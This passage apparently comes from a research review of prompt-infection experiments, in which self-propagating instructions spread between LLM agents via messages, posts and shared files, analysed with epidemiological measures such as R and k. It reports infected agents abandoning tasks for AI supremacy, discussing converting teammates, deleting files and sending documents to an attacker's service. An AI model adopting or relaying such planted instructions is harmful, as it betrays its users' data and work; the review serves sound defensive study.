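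This agent could message all five teammates in the one-hop layout, but only one in the two-hop layout, and that teammate could then message the other four. At the end, the agents learned that their context was about to disappear and had one last turn to write down what mattered to them. An agent counted as infected if its final memory file clearly advocated the planted idea.

Ideas spread well in the one-hop layout, especially harmless ones. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the infected agent wrote to its teammates about whales and suggested a project on whale communication. Agents that were initially uninfected then sent each other specifications for it. In a run with Gemini 3 Flash, agents abandoned their tasks to work for AI supremacy. Seriously harmful acts were rare, and the agents went as far as running a network command for the cause in only one of 20 trials. However, they fairly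 often discussed converting or excluding teammates that had not joined.

Adoption was much lower in the two-hop layout because the agent in the middle usually failed to infect the others. In the one-hop layout, the first agent can infect the entire team by itself and keep sending reminders throughout the session, so the whole team can become infected even if R is zero for every other agent. Only the two-hop layout requires a newly infected agent to spread the instruction.

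The two-hop figures may be low partly because the researchers had selected the instructions for success in the one-hop layout. When they selected instructions over two hops for the chains, infection rates held up over many more hops. When they used the team's ideological instructions in the chains unchanged, the AI supremacy and German dominance instructions infected no agents, and the whale instruction lasted only a few hops. The other three reached hop 10, but with low and declining ideology scores.

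### Which agents pass it on

Whether an idea spread depended heavily on the model, though newer or more capable models weren't always more resistant. In the coding team, the AI supremacy idea infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread on nearly all the models. DeepSeek V3.2 was an exception for the AI welfare idea, but mainly because it did not write to its memory file, where the researchers looked for infection.

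When the chains carried action instructions, the models ranked differently in susceptibility. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, although both had resisted AI supremacy in the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant with the default SOUL.md and somewhat less so when the file was empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Even the first agent, which started with the instruction in its SOUL.md, rejected it, deleted it and warned the agent it was supposed to infect.

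The researchers had developed these instructions on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so lower rates on other models could mean only that the text was poorly suited to them. That explanation is less plausible for Sonnet 4.6, since attempts to develop harmless instructions specifically for it also failed. In a mixed population, agents running on an immune model would not pass the instructions on. If half of an agent's contacts ran on such a model, the agent would need twice as many contacts to reach the threshold.

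Harmful content generally spread less well than harmless content. No harmful ideology spread along the chains with Claude Haiku 4.5, and an instruction to leak secrets failed completely on that model but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. All four action instructions spread on both models, including one to delete a user's files. Agents accepted harmful actions when they believed the actions were useful. A model's refusal to adopt an openly harmful ideology therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will pass on an instruction to take a harmful action.

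Infected agents also sometimes spread the instruction without carrying out the action exactly as specified. This happened most often with an instruction to install software from an unknown source, because some agents inspected the installation script before running it.

Agents with an empty SOUL.md were the most susceptible, but a set personality, such as a pirate's, did not protect agents from the action instructions. Coding tasks reduced the spread mainly by distracting infected agents, which would start a session, find project files from the last one, and continue the work without mentioning the instruction. Tasks therefore lowered p mostly by reducing how often agents passed the instruction on, and had less effect on how persuasive it was when they did. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of messages and cut infections substantially. Adding a short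 warning about self-propagating ideas to SOUL.md stopped infections entirely.

The default chains lacked most of these obstacles. Agents woke with almost no work to do, were already connected to a partner, and could talk for ten turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that real interactions could be much sparser, and that agents in some real systems may be unable to edit their own system prompts. The instruction did much worse in an ordinary file, so the 55% rate probably does not apply to agents whose system prompts are fixed.

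### A simulated social network

The researchers tested whether an instruction could spread through public posts on Clawstagram, a local copy of Moltbook that they had six agents fill with posts and comments. Each hop had two stages. In the first, an uninfected agent browsed the site, where the newest post contained the instruction, and had to save the instruction to its files. The researchers then wiped the agent's context, moved the site forward by two simulated hours and woke the agent again. The chain continued only if the agent then wrote a post that could infect the next reader.

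Instructions passed on by text alone never infected an agent at hop 2. The researchers made many attempts with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, including some with an empty SOUL.md and some with a harmless message. A few posts infected their first reader, but the infected agents' own posts mixed the instruction with the philosophical discussions already on the site, which diluted it too much to infect anyone else.

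The researchers had only limited success, and only when ordinary software did the copying. In this version, an installation script replaced the SOUL.md of the agent that ran it with an infected one, so the agent did not have to save the text accurately. Over one hop, about 60% of attempts succeeded with Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% with GPT-5.4, and none with Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test further hops.

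Spreading a message may have been harder on Clawstagram than on a real network in one respect, because an agent returning to the site often recognised the same few names and may have seen little point in repeating its message to them. But the researchers always made sure that the agent came across the infected post, which on a large site would have to compete with other posts for attention. They think spreading on the real Moltbook would be even harder.

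The Clawstagram results are good evidence against instructions spreading easily from post to post. But a small number of runs would probably miss an instruction that infects only 1% of its readers. Such an instruction could still infect a growing number of agents if each post had more than 100 uninfected readers and every infected reader posted an equally infectious version.

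## Spread through shared documents in simulated workplaces

Papadopoulos and colleagues arranged every meeting in their chains, so an infected agent always had another agent to infect. In an office, whether an agent reads a document that carries the instruction depends on what people are working on. To study this, researchers need a group of agents that do their own work while an instruction circulates.

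*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an early simulated society of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent stored its conversations as memories but retrieved only the three that ranked highest, based partly on an importance score. An instruction with a score of 10 infected the whole population. The number of infected agents followed a logistic curve, rising quickly and then levelling off as uninfected agents ran out. With a score of 1.94, the instruction ranked too low, and the infection was gone after about three turns.

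The agents met in the same way in both cases, but infected agents stayed infectious for different lengths of time, because an agent can't pass on a memory that it never retrieves. Lee and Tiwari still chose the pairs at random, which isn't how people exchange work. *Share-Borne AI Virus* replaced the random pairs with a schedule of everyday tasks.

### Thirty-six small groups

The researchers built 36 test settings with 3 to 12 people in each, and gave every person one private assistant. Half are workplaces in customer support, software engineering or healthcare operations, and half come from personal life, such as organising a party. A language model generated the people, their files and their tasks, and human annotators checked every setting.

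Each setting runs for 10 to 20 time steps. At each step, some of the people ask their assistants to read, write or edit a file. The assistants can't message each other or see each other's memories, so an instruction can move between them only in a file. At the start of a run, one agent has a seed document and everything else is clean. All the assistants in a run use the same model. They keep their notes in OpenClaw's MEMORY.md file, which has no screening by default. The researchers ran every setting twice on each of four models.

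The researchers developed a separate instruction for each model in settings other than the test settings, stopping once it reached a second agent often enough, and then left it unchanged. The results therefore describe instructions that they already knew could spread. The instruction carried a different goal in each test setting, from a preference for a brand of soft drink to repeatedly running an attacker's software. Finding an instruction that spread often enough took about 37 times as many trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna as for GPT-OSS-120B. For Grok 4.6, the researchers stopped because of cost before finding one that met their standard, and left the model out.

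The design also favours spread. Every schedule contains a route from the seed to every person, through files that people read in the right order, and a real office might not have one. More importantly, the instruction in the main experiments told infected agents to send each document they wrote to a service run by the attacker, which returned the document with a fresh copy of the original instruction. The agent still had to remember the goal, write it into an unrelated document and call the service, but small changes in wording couldn't build up from hop to hop the way they did in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains. Between 96% and 100% of infected agents sent the service at least one document, which also gave the attacker copies of people's work.

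### How deep the chains went

The seed here is a document, so the first agent it infects is at hop 1, not hop 0 as in the Galton–Watson process. An agent counted as infected if a second model judged that the agent's memory preserved the goal, in any wording.

| Model | S(1) | S(2) | S(3) | S(4) | Agents infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% | 47% |
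| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

The seed infected at least one agent in most runs on every model, but the models differed more at later hops. At hop 4, about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Luna's chains were still going, compared with three-quarters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

Hop survival measures how deep a chain goes, not how many agents it infects. If one agent writes a report that infects nine colleagues, the outbreak is large but only two hops deep. In a group of three, no chain can reach hop 4, however infectious the instruction is.

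Harmful goals spread less far. The researchers repeated the experiment with goals such as weakening a security control or falsifying a financial record, using one run per setting. S(4) dropped to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 11% for Kimi-K2.6, 19% for GPT-OSS-120B and 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One measure rose on two models, according to the paper's figures, although the paper says that none did. Among agents that accepted the goal, the share that also kept the directions for spreading it went from 73% to 80% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 71% to 89% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

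The type of group made little difference. Across the four models together, the share of agents infected ranged from 62% in healthcare operations to 69% in software engineering. This share had almost no correlation with group size, the number of sharing partners or other measures of the network, but the researchers had generated all the networks in a similar way, so these measures didn't vary much. On the two more resistant models, the instruction could infect everyone in one group and nobody in another with the same workload. Which files the seed got into, and who read them, apparently mattered more than how busy the group was.

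### Correcting for runs that ended too soon

A chain that reaches hop 3 at the last time step might have reached hop 4 if the simulation had continued, so its length is right-censored. This was the case for 65 of 69 runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Counting these chains as finished would make the instruction look less persistent than it was.

The researchers count a run as censored if every agent is infected at the end, or if the run ends within three time steps of the chain reaching its deepest hop. They chose three because 90% of the observed delays between hops were no longer than that. If a chain goes longer without a new hop, they treat it as dead.

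They then use the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, describe it as multiplying a sequence of conditional probabilities. To survive two years, a patient has to survive the first and then, having done so, the second. Patients contribute to the calculation for as long as doctors can follow them. For chains of infection, let nⱼ be the number of runs that reach at least hop j, and dⱼ the number that the researchers count as dying there. The corrected hop survival is

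S(h) = S(1) × (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each hop before h. By this estimate, 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's chains and 73% of GPT-OSS-120B's would still be going at hop 7.

Suppose ten runs reach hop 1. Five go on to hop 2, two die out with plenty of time left, and the end of the simulation cuts off the other three. The uncorrected survival from hop 1 to hop 2 is 50%. The formula gives 1 − 2/10, or 80%, because it counts the three interrupted runs as if they had reached hop 2. Leaving those three out gives five out of seven, or 71%. The correction therefore somewhat overstates survival, and the overstatement is largest where many runs end at the same hop.

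Other problems push the estimate down. Clark and colleagues stress that the method is valid only if censoring is unrelated to what would have happened next. That condition probably fails here, because a run is censored when the instruction has infected the whole group, and the most infectious chains are the most likely to do that. Once they drop out, the calculation uses weaker chains to represent them at later hops. The researchers may also have counted some slow chains as dead, since about one delay in ten was longer than three steps.

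The researchers also fitted a single continuation probability, p, the chance that a chain at any hop goes on to the next. This calculation leaves out the interrupted attempts. Widening or narrowing the three-step window by one step changed p by at most 0.04.

| Model | p | 95% confidence interval | Hops until half the chains have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 2 |
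| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.97 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.98 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 34 |

The estimate in the bottom row depends on only four chains that ended before observation stopped. Its interval extends to 1.00, at which no chain would ever end, so the figure of 34 hops is little more than a guess. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Luna is much more reliable because many of its chains ended well before observation stopped.

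### Why a continuation probability is not R

The probability p measures whether a whole chain continues, which happens if at least one of the agents at its latest hop infects another agent, no matter how many they infect in total. The reproduction number R is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects, so it can exceed 1, while p can't. GPT-5.6 Luna's p of 0.71 therefore doesn't show that R is below 1 or that the instruction can't sustain itself.

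Suppose an infected agent has a 50% chance of infecting three others and otherwise infects nobody. R is 1.5, yet a chain with a single infected agent continues only half the time. If it continues, three agents are infected at the next hop, and the chance that at least one of them passes the instruction on is 87.5%. R equals the chance that a single infected agent continues the chain only when each agent can infect at most one other, as in a line. In larger simulations with 30 agents, *Share-Borne AI Virus* estimated an early R of 1.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose p was 0.71 in the small groups.

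The difference matters most when researchers extend a survival curve past the hops they observed. With a constant p below 1, S(h) equals S(1) × pʰ⁻¹, which shrinks to zero, so every chain eventually dies, even at p = 0.98. In a branching process with R above 1, survival instead levels off at 1 minus the extinction probability, a standard result that Bürger (2026) builds on in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*. Chains that survive tend to have more infected agents at each hop, so their chance of continuing approaches 1.

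The table compares the two for a chain that starts with one infected agent. The branching process has Poisson offspring and R = 1.5. Both columns begin with a 78% chance of reaching the next hop.

| Hops after the first infected agent | Constant continuation probability | Branching process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 47% | 64% |
| 5 | 28% | 61% |
| 10 | 8% | 58% |

Bürger derives a bound on how long survival takes to level off. For this process, survival is within 5% of its final value after five hops, so an experiment could in principle tell the two patterns apart without following chains very far.

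The fitted p is a fair summary of how chains behaved over a few hops among a handful of people, but it is poor evidence about whether they would die out in a company with thousands of assistants. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna chains that reached hop 1, 71% reached hop 2. The rates for the next two steps were 70% and 60%. On the other three models, the rate rose slightly at hop 3 and then dropped sharply at hop 4. In a branching process above the threshold, this rate should rise steadily, but that assumes an unlimited supply of uninfected agents. By hop 4, many of these groups were running out of people and time.

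### Encounters and conversion

To find out what held the instruction back, the researchers looked at every file that an uninfected agent read and the second model had checked. The encounter rate, which is how often these files were carriers, ranged from 0.18 to 0.55 across the models. The conversion rate, which is how often an agent that read a carrier then adopted the goal, was above that range for every model. It was 1.00 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.94 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.76 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

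Infected agents almost never recovered, so forgetting does not explain why carriers were scarce. Agents kept both the goal and the directions for spreading it at a rate of about 1.0 for as long as 15 time steps, whereas a low-ranked instruction in Lee and Tiwari's society fell out of use within a few turns. The instruction was lost when infected agents wrote new files. Overall, 69% of these files contained the goal. The figure was 83% to 86% for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about half that for the other two models. Each time an infected agent wrote a file without the instruction, its colleagues had one fewer chance to become infected.

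The paper concludes that, after the first infection, spread depends mainly on how often agents encounter carriers rather than on how well a model resists them. The figures are better evidence that encounters matter than that resistance doesn't. All four models worked in the same settings, where the same people requested the same tasks in the same order. If the encounter rate was several times higher in one model's runs than in another's, the models' behaviour must have caused most of the difference. When a model converts less readily, fewer infected agents write files, and when it leaves the instruction out of its files, each infected agent produces fewer carriers. Both effects lower the encounter rate for the other agents, so encounter and conversion are not independent causes that researchers can rank by size.

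Because the encounter rate is low, spread could get much worse if carriers became more common, whereas conversion is already near its ceiling on two of the models. Lowering conversion would still help, because R is a product and halving either conversion or the number of encounters halves it.

Reading more files doesn't necessarily mean encountering more carriers, either. Agents in the busiest settings received almost four times as many files from others as agents in the quietest. Yet Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna had their lowest infection rates in the busiest settings, at 22% and 26%. Only 12% and 14% of the files that their uninfected agents read were carriers, and conversion fell to about 0.55. The many clean files that a busy group produces may crowd out the carriers. But these groups were also the largest and ran the longest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of workload from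 that of size.

### Without the outside service

In all of these runs, the attacker's service restored the instruction at every hop. If a company blocked its assistants from contacting unknown servers, the service could not do this, and agents would have to reproduce the instruction themselves. The researchers tested this case on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running 30 of the settings twice each. The instruction reached hop 1 in 38% of runs, hop 2 in 30% and hop 3 in 12%. A single seed infected 21% of agents on average.

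That is far below DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 100%, 93% and 93%, but the service doesn't account for the whole gap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a different model, and the researchers used a stricter test, counting an agent as infected only if it had kept both the goal and the directions for spreading. They also put modest effort into developing this instruction, so they treat the figures as a lower bound. Nobody has run the same model with and without the service under the same definition of infection.

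Omission limited the spread more than alteration did. When infected agents wrote a new file, they left the instruction out 32% of the time at the first hop and about 65% of the time at the second and third. Of the copies that did get through, 72% to 80% kept the directions for spreading word for word. The later percentages come from few files, with only 14 carriers at the second hop and 5 at the third. This differs from Papadopoulos and colleagues' ideology chains, in which the text kept spreading while its content faded. Agents in those chains could bring up the idea in their own words during a conversation, whereas an assistant asked for a shift report can write it without including the instruction.

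The fitted continuation probability was 0.73, close to GPT-5.6 Luna's 0.71 with the service, but the rate varied from step to step. After correcting for censoring, about nine in ten of the chains that had infected one agent went on to a second, and only about half of those reached a third. The researchers call the first infection the bottleneck, but on these figures the step from the second agent to the third was nearly as hard.

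The kind of work may affect spread more without the service. The instruction reached hop 2 in five of ten healthcare runs and one of ten personal productivity runs. The researchers suggest that the text fits naturally into structured briefings but not into more conversational tasks. This explanation is reasonable, but ten runs per setting is a small sample.

These tests also left encounters to chance. *CARI* (2026) removed that obstacle for coding agents by having each new agent run a file that the previous one created. The instruction lasted for all five hops without a service to restore it.

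## Estimating reproduction numbers from logs

A hop-survival curve shows how deep chains went, but estimating R requires knowing how many others each infected agent infected. Epidemiologists can rarely observe this, but a simulation can log every file an agent reads or writes and every change to its memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used such logs to work out who infected whom in 12 runs with 30 agents each, and calculated R by counting infections. Zhang and colleagues instead multiplied a success rate by an assumed number of contacts, and the EvoMal researchers multiplied three factors they had measured separately.

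The runs used three new settings, each with 30 people, up to 60 time steps and about 190 tasks. The researchers ran each setting once on each of the four models from their small groups, with the same kind of instruction and the same outside service. Each run started with three seed documents, each held by a different agent. Runs ended after 51 to 55 steps, once every agent was infected or the instruction could no longer reach an uninfected one.

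### From a log to a transmission tree

The reconstruction has four steps:

1. Date each infection. An agent's infection time is the first step at which it saves the attack's goal to memory or writes a document containing the goal. As in the small groups, a second model judges whether the goal is there.
2. Choose a parent. The researchers take the last document the agent read before its infection, considering only seed documents and documents by agents that were already infected. The document's author is the parent. If it was a seed document, the agent has no parent and starts a new branch.
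3. Count how many agents each infected agent is the parent of. The average of these counts is R.
4. Fit a negative binomial distribution to the counts to get k, which is small when a few agents cause most infections.

An invented log of six agents, A to F, shows the counting. F never becomes infected.

| Step | Entry in the log | What it adds to the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the seed report and saves the goal | A, infected at step 1 by the seed |
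| 2 | A writes a memo | |
| 3 | B reads A's memo and saves the goal | B, infected at step 3, parent A |
| 4 | B writes a budget | |
| 5 | C reads A's memo and saves nothing | |
| 6 | C reads B's budget and saves the goal | C, infected at step 6, parent B |
| 7 | D reads A's memo and saves the goal | D, infected at step 7, parent A |
| 8 | E reads A's memo and saves nothing | |
| 9 | E reads F's schedule and saves the goal | E, infected at step 9, parent A, because F is uninfected |
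| 10 | E writes a plan, and the run ends | |

Agent A infected three others, B infected one, and C, D and E infected none. The five agents caused four infections, an average of 0.8. The average over all infected agents is below 1 in every outbreak, because each has at most one parent and the first has none, so it can't show whether an instruction could sustain itself. A and B, which became infected while most agents were still clean, average 2 infections each. *Share-Borne AI Virus* likewise reports R separately for agents infected early and late.

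The generation intervals are 2 steps from A to B, 3 from B to C, 6 from A to D and 8 from A to E, so the median is 4.5.

C's parent is uncertain. The rule attributes C to B's budget, but A's memo may have persuaded C one step earlier. In that case A would have four offspring and B none. R would stay the same, both overall and for the early agents, but k would fall from about 0.7 to about 0.3, estimated by matching the variance of the counts to R + R²/k. Five agents are far too few to estimate k, but the example shows why a wrong parent can distort k more than R.

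### What the 12 runs showed

By the end of each run, the instruction had infected 90% to 100% of agents on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77% to 97% on Kimi-K2.6 and 60% to 80% on GPT-5.6 Luna. The table pools the three runs on each model.

| Model | Agents infected by step 15 | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16 to 30 | k | Median generation interval, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
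| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 1.32 | 0.94 | Over 1,000 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 10 |
| All four | 103 | 1.66 | Not reported | 0.79 | 10 |

Early R is above 1 on every model, and later R is below 1 as uninfected agents become scarce. Some drop was inevitable because the average R over a whole outbreak is always below 1, so when the early agents average above 1, the rest must average below it.

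These are case reproduction numbers, also called cohort reproduction numbers, which give the average number of agents later infected by each agent infected in a given period. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) contrasts them with the instantaneous reproduction number, the average number of infections one infected individual would cause if conditions stayed as they were at a single moment. The two can differ when conditions change. If a company blocked the outside service at step 20, the case reproduction number for agents infected at step 15 would drop, but the instantaneous reproduction number at step 15 would not.

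Half of the generation intervals were between 7 and 16 steps. A reader's infection typically came only 3 steps after an agent wrote the carrier, so the infected agent apparently spent much of the interval waiting for a suitable writing task. The researchers likewise attribute the interval mainly to the schedule. The steps are simulated and don't correspond to any number of hours or days. A run of about 50 steps covers only about five typical generations.

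### Agents and documents that infected many others

Across the 12 runs, 318 agents became infected. Of these, 53% infected no one, while the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Even if every infected agent had the same expected number of offspring, just under 1, chance alone would leave more than a third infecting no one and the top 20% causing roughly half of transmissions. GPT-5.6 Luna's runs fit this pattern. Its top 20% caused 49% of transmissions, and none of its agents infected more than three others, so its fitted k has no effective upper limit. For the other models, the top 20% caused between 65% and 80%.

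The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 other agents, and each was the most widely read agent in its run. But having many readers did not make an agent more susceptible. Among agents with at least five turns, 93% of those with many readers became infected, compared with 92% of those with few.

Most of a large spreader's infections came through a single document. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a document that a seed agent wrote at step 5 infected 14 readers over the next 41 steps. Those readers and the agents they infected, directly or indirectly, made up 22 of the run's 30 infections. All 14 readers count as the seed agent's infections in the tree.

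Seed documents can infect several agents without raising R. In another DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a seed agent read its document but never adopted the goal. Three other agents later read the same document, and all of them became infected. These three and the 22 agents further down their branches made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. The three had no parent among the agents, so they count as new starting points in the tree. R measures only how well infected agents pass the instruction on, so it leaves out infections that come directly from the attacker's document.

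Documents also let a chain resume after a long pause. In a GPT-OSS-120B run, one seed's branch infected nobody for 23 steps and then infected five more agents. If the log had ended during that pause, the three-step rule the researchers used to correct for censoring in the small groups would have counted the branch as dead.

### Sources of error

Each early estimate of R is based on 19 to 30 agents. On Kimi-K2.6, 25 early agents caused 53 infections, and one of those agents caused 19 of them. Without that agent, R would be 1.42 instead of 2.12, and Kimi-K2.6 would drop from the highest early R to below GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On GPT-5.6 Luna, 19 agents caused 25 infections, which gives an R of 1.32. If the number of infections per agent follows a Poisson distribution, the standard error is about 0.26, so the true value could be somewhat below 1.

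Agents infected late had little time to infect others before the run ended. *Real-time Estimates in Early Detection of SARS* (Cauchemez, Boëlle and colleagues, 2006) describes the same problem with diseases. Before that paper, epidemiologists could estimate R only in retrospect, for periods whose secondary cases had all been detected. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports no R for agents infected after step 30, but its superspreading figures still include them. Among agents infected by step 30, 43% infected no one, compared with 53% in the full data, and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions, compared with 69%. Transmission was still uneven among these earlier agents, but part of the concentration in the full data is an effect of when the runs stopped. If the researchers fitted k to the full data, their estimate is probably too low for the same reason.

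Saturation lowers early R. By step 15, 103 of the 360 agents in the 12 runs (29%) were infected. Many of the early agents' carriers must have reached agents that already had the instruction, so 1.66 is an estimate of R partway through an outbreak, not of R0. Saturation was even stronger in the run with the largest spreader, which infected 19 agents and left at most ten for the others to infect.

Infection tends to reach well-connected members first, as Freedman and colleagues found in their network epidemics, and this can raise early R. In 11 of the 12 agent runs, agents with more readers tended to become infected earlier, so early R describes agents with more readers than usual. The schedule also gave those agents earlier turns, which may partly explain the order. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates can differ greatly depending on the type of data and how researchers group it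 over time.

Up to nine of the early infections on each model were seed agents, which the researchers chose at random from positions far apart in the network. A random member of a network usually has fewer contacts than the members it infects, so counting seed agents can make the estimate of R0 too low. Murray Kearney and colleagues avoid this problem in their disease simulations by measuring R0 from the second generation. The agent data had so few early infections that leaving out the seed agents would have made the estimates even less precise.

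The choice of parent is another source of error. The rule requires the parent document to have been written by an infected agent, but doesn't require it to contain the goal. The judging model found the goal in 23 of the 24 cases where it had examined the parent document, but these cases cover only a small part of the tree. Of the infected agents other than the seeds, 90% had read no document labelled as a carrier before the one that infected them. Few therefore had another obvious candidate for parent, though the judging model had not examined every document. Some infected agents had no identifiable parent. The branches that start from the seeds cover between 58% and 100% of a run's infections, and any missing links make R too low.

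Publishing many possible trees for the agent runs, instead of one, would give a range for k, which depends on how the offspring are divided among parents. *A statistical framework for comparing epidemic forests* (2025) calls such a collection an epidemic forest. The trees in a forest have the same infected individuals and infection times but differ in who infected whom. The study built forests of 200 trees from simulated outbreaks.

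The negative binomial fit also assumes that each agent's number of offspring is independent of its parent's. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) drops this assumption when fitting real disease transmission trees, and lets an individual's expected number of offspring depend partly on that of whoever infected it. This could matter for agents if widely read agents tend to read each other's documents. An instruction would then spread differently through two populations with the same R and k if large spreaders tended to infect other large spreaders in only one of them.

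All of these calculations start from labels that DeepSeek-V4-Flash assigned. The researchers audited the labels by hand and found no errors, and a generic classifier separated infected memories from clean ones perfectly. Mislabelling therefore seems a smaller problem than the others, but an error would affect more than one agent. If the judging model dated an agent's infection too late, the tree could not attribute to that agent the infections it had caused before the recorded date.

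R depends heavily on the experiment's settings, including how many encounters the schedule allows. A program fixed in advance who would share files with whom and when. It placed 65% to 80% of agents within three hops of a seed and ensured that two to six independent documents could bring the instruction to each agent. The researchers chose these settings so that outbreaks would neither die out nor saturate trivially, so an early R above 1 is partly a result of their choices. The comparison between models is more informative because all four used the same schedules and seeds. However, the 12 runs cover only three networks, and they don't show how often R would exceed 1 in real offices.

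### Working from infection times

Without a record of who read what, researchers can estimate R from the timing of infections. Wallinga and Teunis (2004) did this for SARS in *Different Epidemic Curves for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Reveal Similar Impacts*, using only the dates on which patients fell ill and the distribution of generation intervals observed in Singapore, which had a mean of 8.4 days. They note that estimating R only requires counting when it is known who infected whom. When it is not known, even 50 cases allow almost 7 × 10⁸² possible networks, too many to check.

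They looked at pairs of cases instead. Let w(τ) be the probability of a generation interval of length τ, and let tᵢ be the date on which case i fell ill. The probability that case j infected case i is

pᵢⱼ = w(tᵢ − tⱼ) / Σₖ w(tᵢ − tₖ)

where the sum covers all the other cases that might have infected i. The reproduction number for case j is then the sum of pᵢⱼ over all cases i. In the invented log, C became infected 5 steps after A and 3 steps after B. If intervals of 3 steps are twice as common as intervals of 5, B gets credit for two-thirds of C's infection and A for one-third.

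Wallinga and Teunis found that each SARS case infected about three others before the World Health Organization's first global alert in March 2003, and about 0.7 afterwards. On simulated epidemics, their estimates were within 5% of the true values on average, or within 15% when reporting was incomplete and generation intervals changed over time. The method can use partial knowledge of who infected whom. *Measles transmission during a large outbreak in California* describes setting pᵢⱼ to 1 wherever investigators had established a link.

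No published study appears to have applied this method to self-propagating instructions. The method needs an infection time for every agent, which a log of memory changes or posts could supply, and a distribution of generation intervals from a similar population, which is harder to obtain. The intervals in *Share-Borne AI Virus* reflect its simulated schedule, and there is little reason to expect the same distribution among agents that check a message board every few minutes.

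The method also assumes that every case not marked as an introduction caught the infection from another case in the data. If many agents picked up the same text from one web page over several days, the calculation would still attribute each infection to earlier agents and produce a plausible R, even if no agent had infected another. A log of what each agent read would show the common source.

### Working from the sizes of finished chains

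Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, need no infection times. Their method uses the total number of cases in each of many separate chains that have died out. Solving the formula for the average size of such a chain, 1/(1 − R), for R gives

R = 1 − 1/(average chain size)

The estimates of R for swine flu rest on the same relation. How much the chain sizes vary gives k.

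The method of estimating R and k from chain sizes was tested on monkeypox cases recorded between 1980 and 1984 in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, where investigators had also traced contacts. Both kinds of data gave an R of 0.30. The estimates of k were also close, at 0.36 from chain sizes and 0.33 from contact tracing, but the 90% confidence interval was much wider from chain sizes (0.16 to 1.47) than from contact tracing (0.19 to 0.64). Chain sizes may therefore be enough to estimate R, while knowing who infected whom makes the estimate of k more precise.

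The estimate of R is below 1 whatever the true value. For the invented log, with one chain of five agents, it is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8, the same as the average over the whole tree. All the chains in a set can die out by chance even when the true R is above 1, so Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith allow the upper end of the confidence interval to exceed 1.

Missing data can bias the estimate of R in either direction. If investigators miss cases at random, chains look shorter and the estimate is too low. If they find one case and then search thoroughly for the rest of its chain, they will record most of the large chains but miss many single cases, which makes the estimate too high. The estimates remain fairly accurate if investigators observe at least 80% of cases. Merging separate chains also makes the estimate too high. The monkeypox data had 125 clusters, some of which contained more than one case that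 had caught the virus from an animal. Treating each cluster as one chain would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.40. In an office, the equivalent mistake would be to record one agent as the offspring of another when both had read the attacker's document.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for agents either. The 12 large runs are unsuitable because the instruction reached nearly every agent in many of them, and each started from three seeds. The small-group runs without the outside service are more suitable, since the instruction infected few or no agents in many of them, but in 12 of the 23 where it infected any, the chain was unfinished when the run ended. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* adjusts the calculation for clusters that were unfinished when counting stopped, so unfinished chains need not rule the method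 out. The group size of 3 to 12 agents would still be a problem, because running out of uninfected agents keeps chains short, which makes R look lower and transmission look more even than they are.

### Estimates from public posts

Moltbook, the social network for agents, provides much larger logs than any simulation. Its comments are linked to the earlier comments they answer, so researchers can draw reply trees without guessing at parents. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) found that when a comment received a direct reply, the reply typically arrived within seconds. To handle right-censoring, Eziz measured replies within a fixed period, such as an hour, and excluded unanswered comments posted too late to be observed for the full period. Using a fixed period would also make early and late infections in a simulated outbreak easier to compare.

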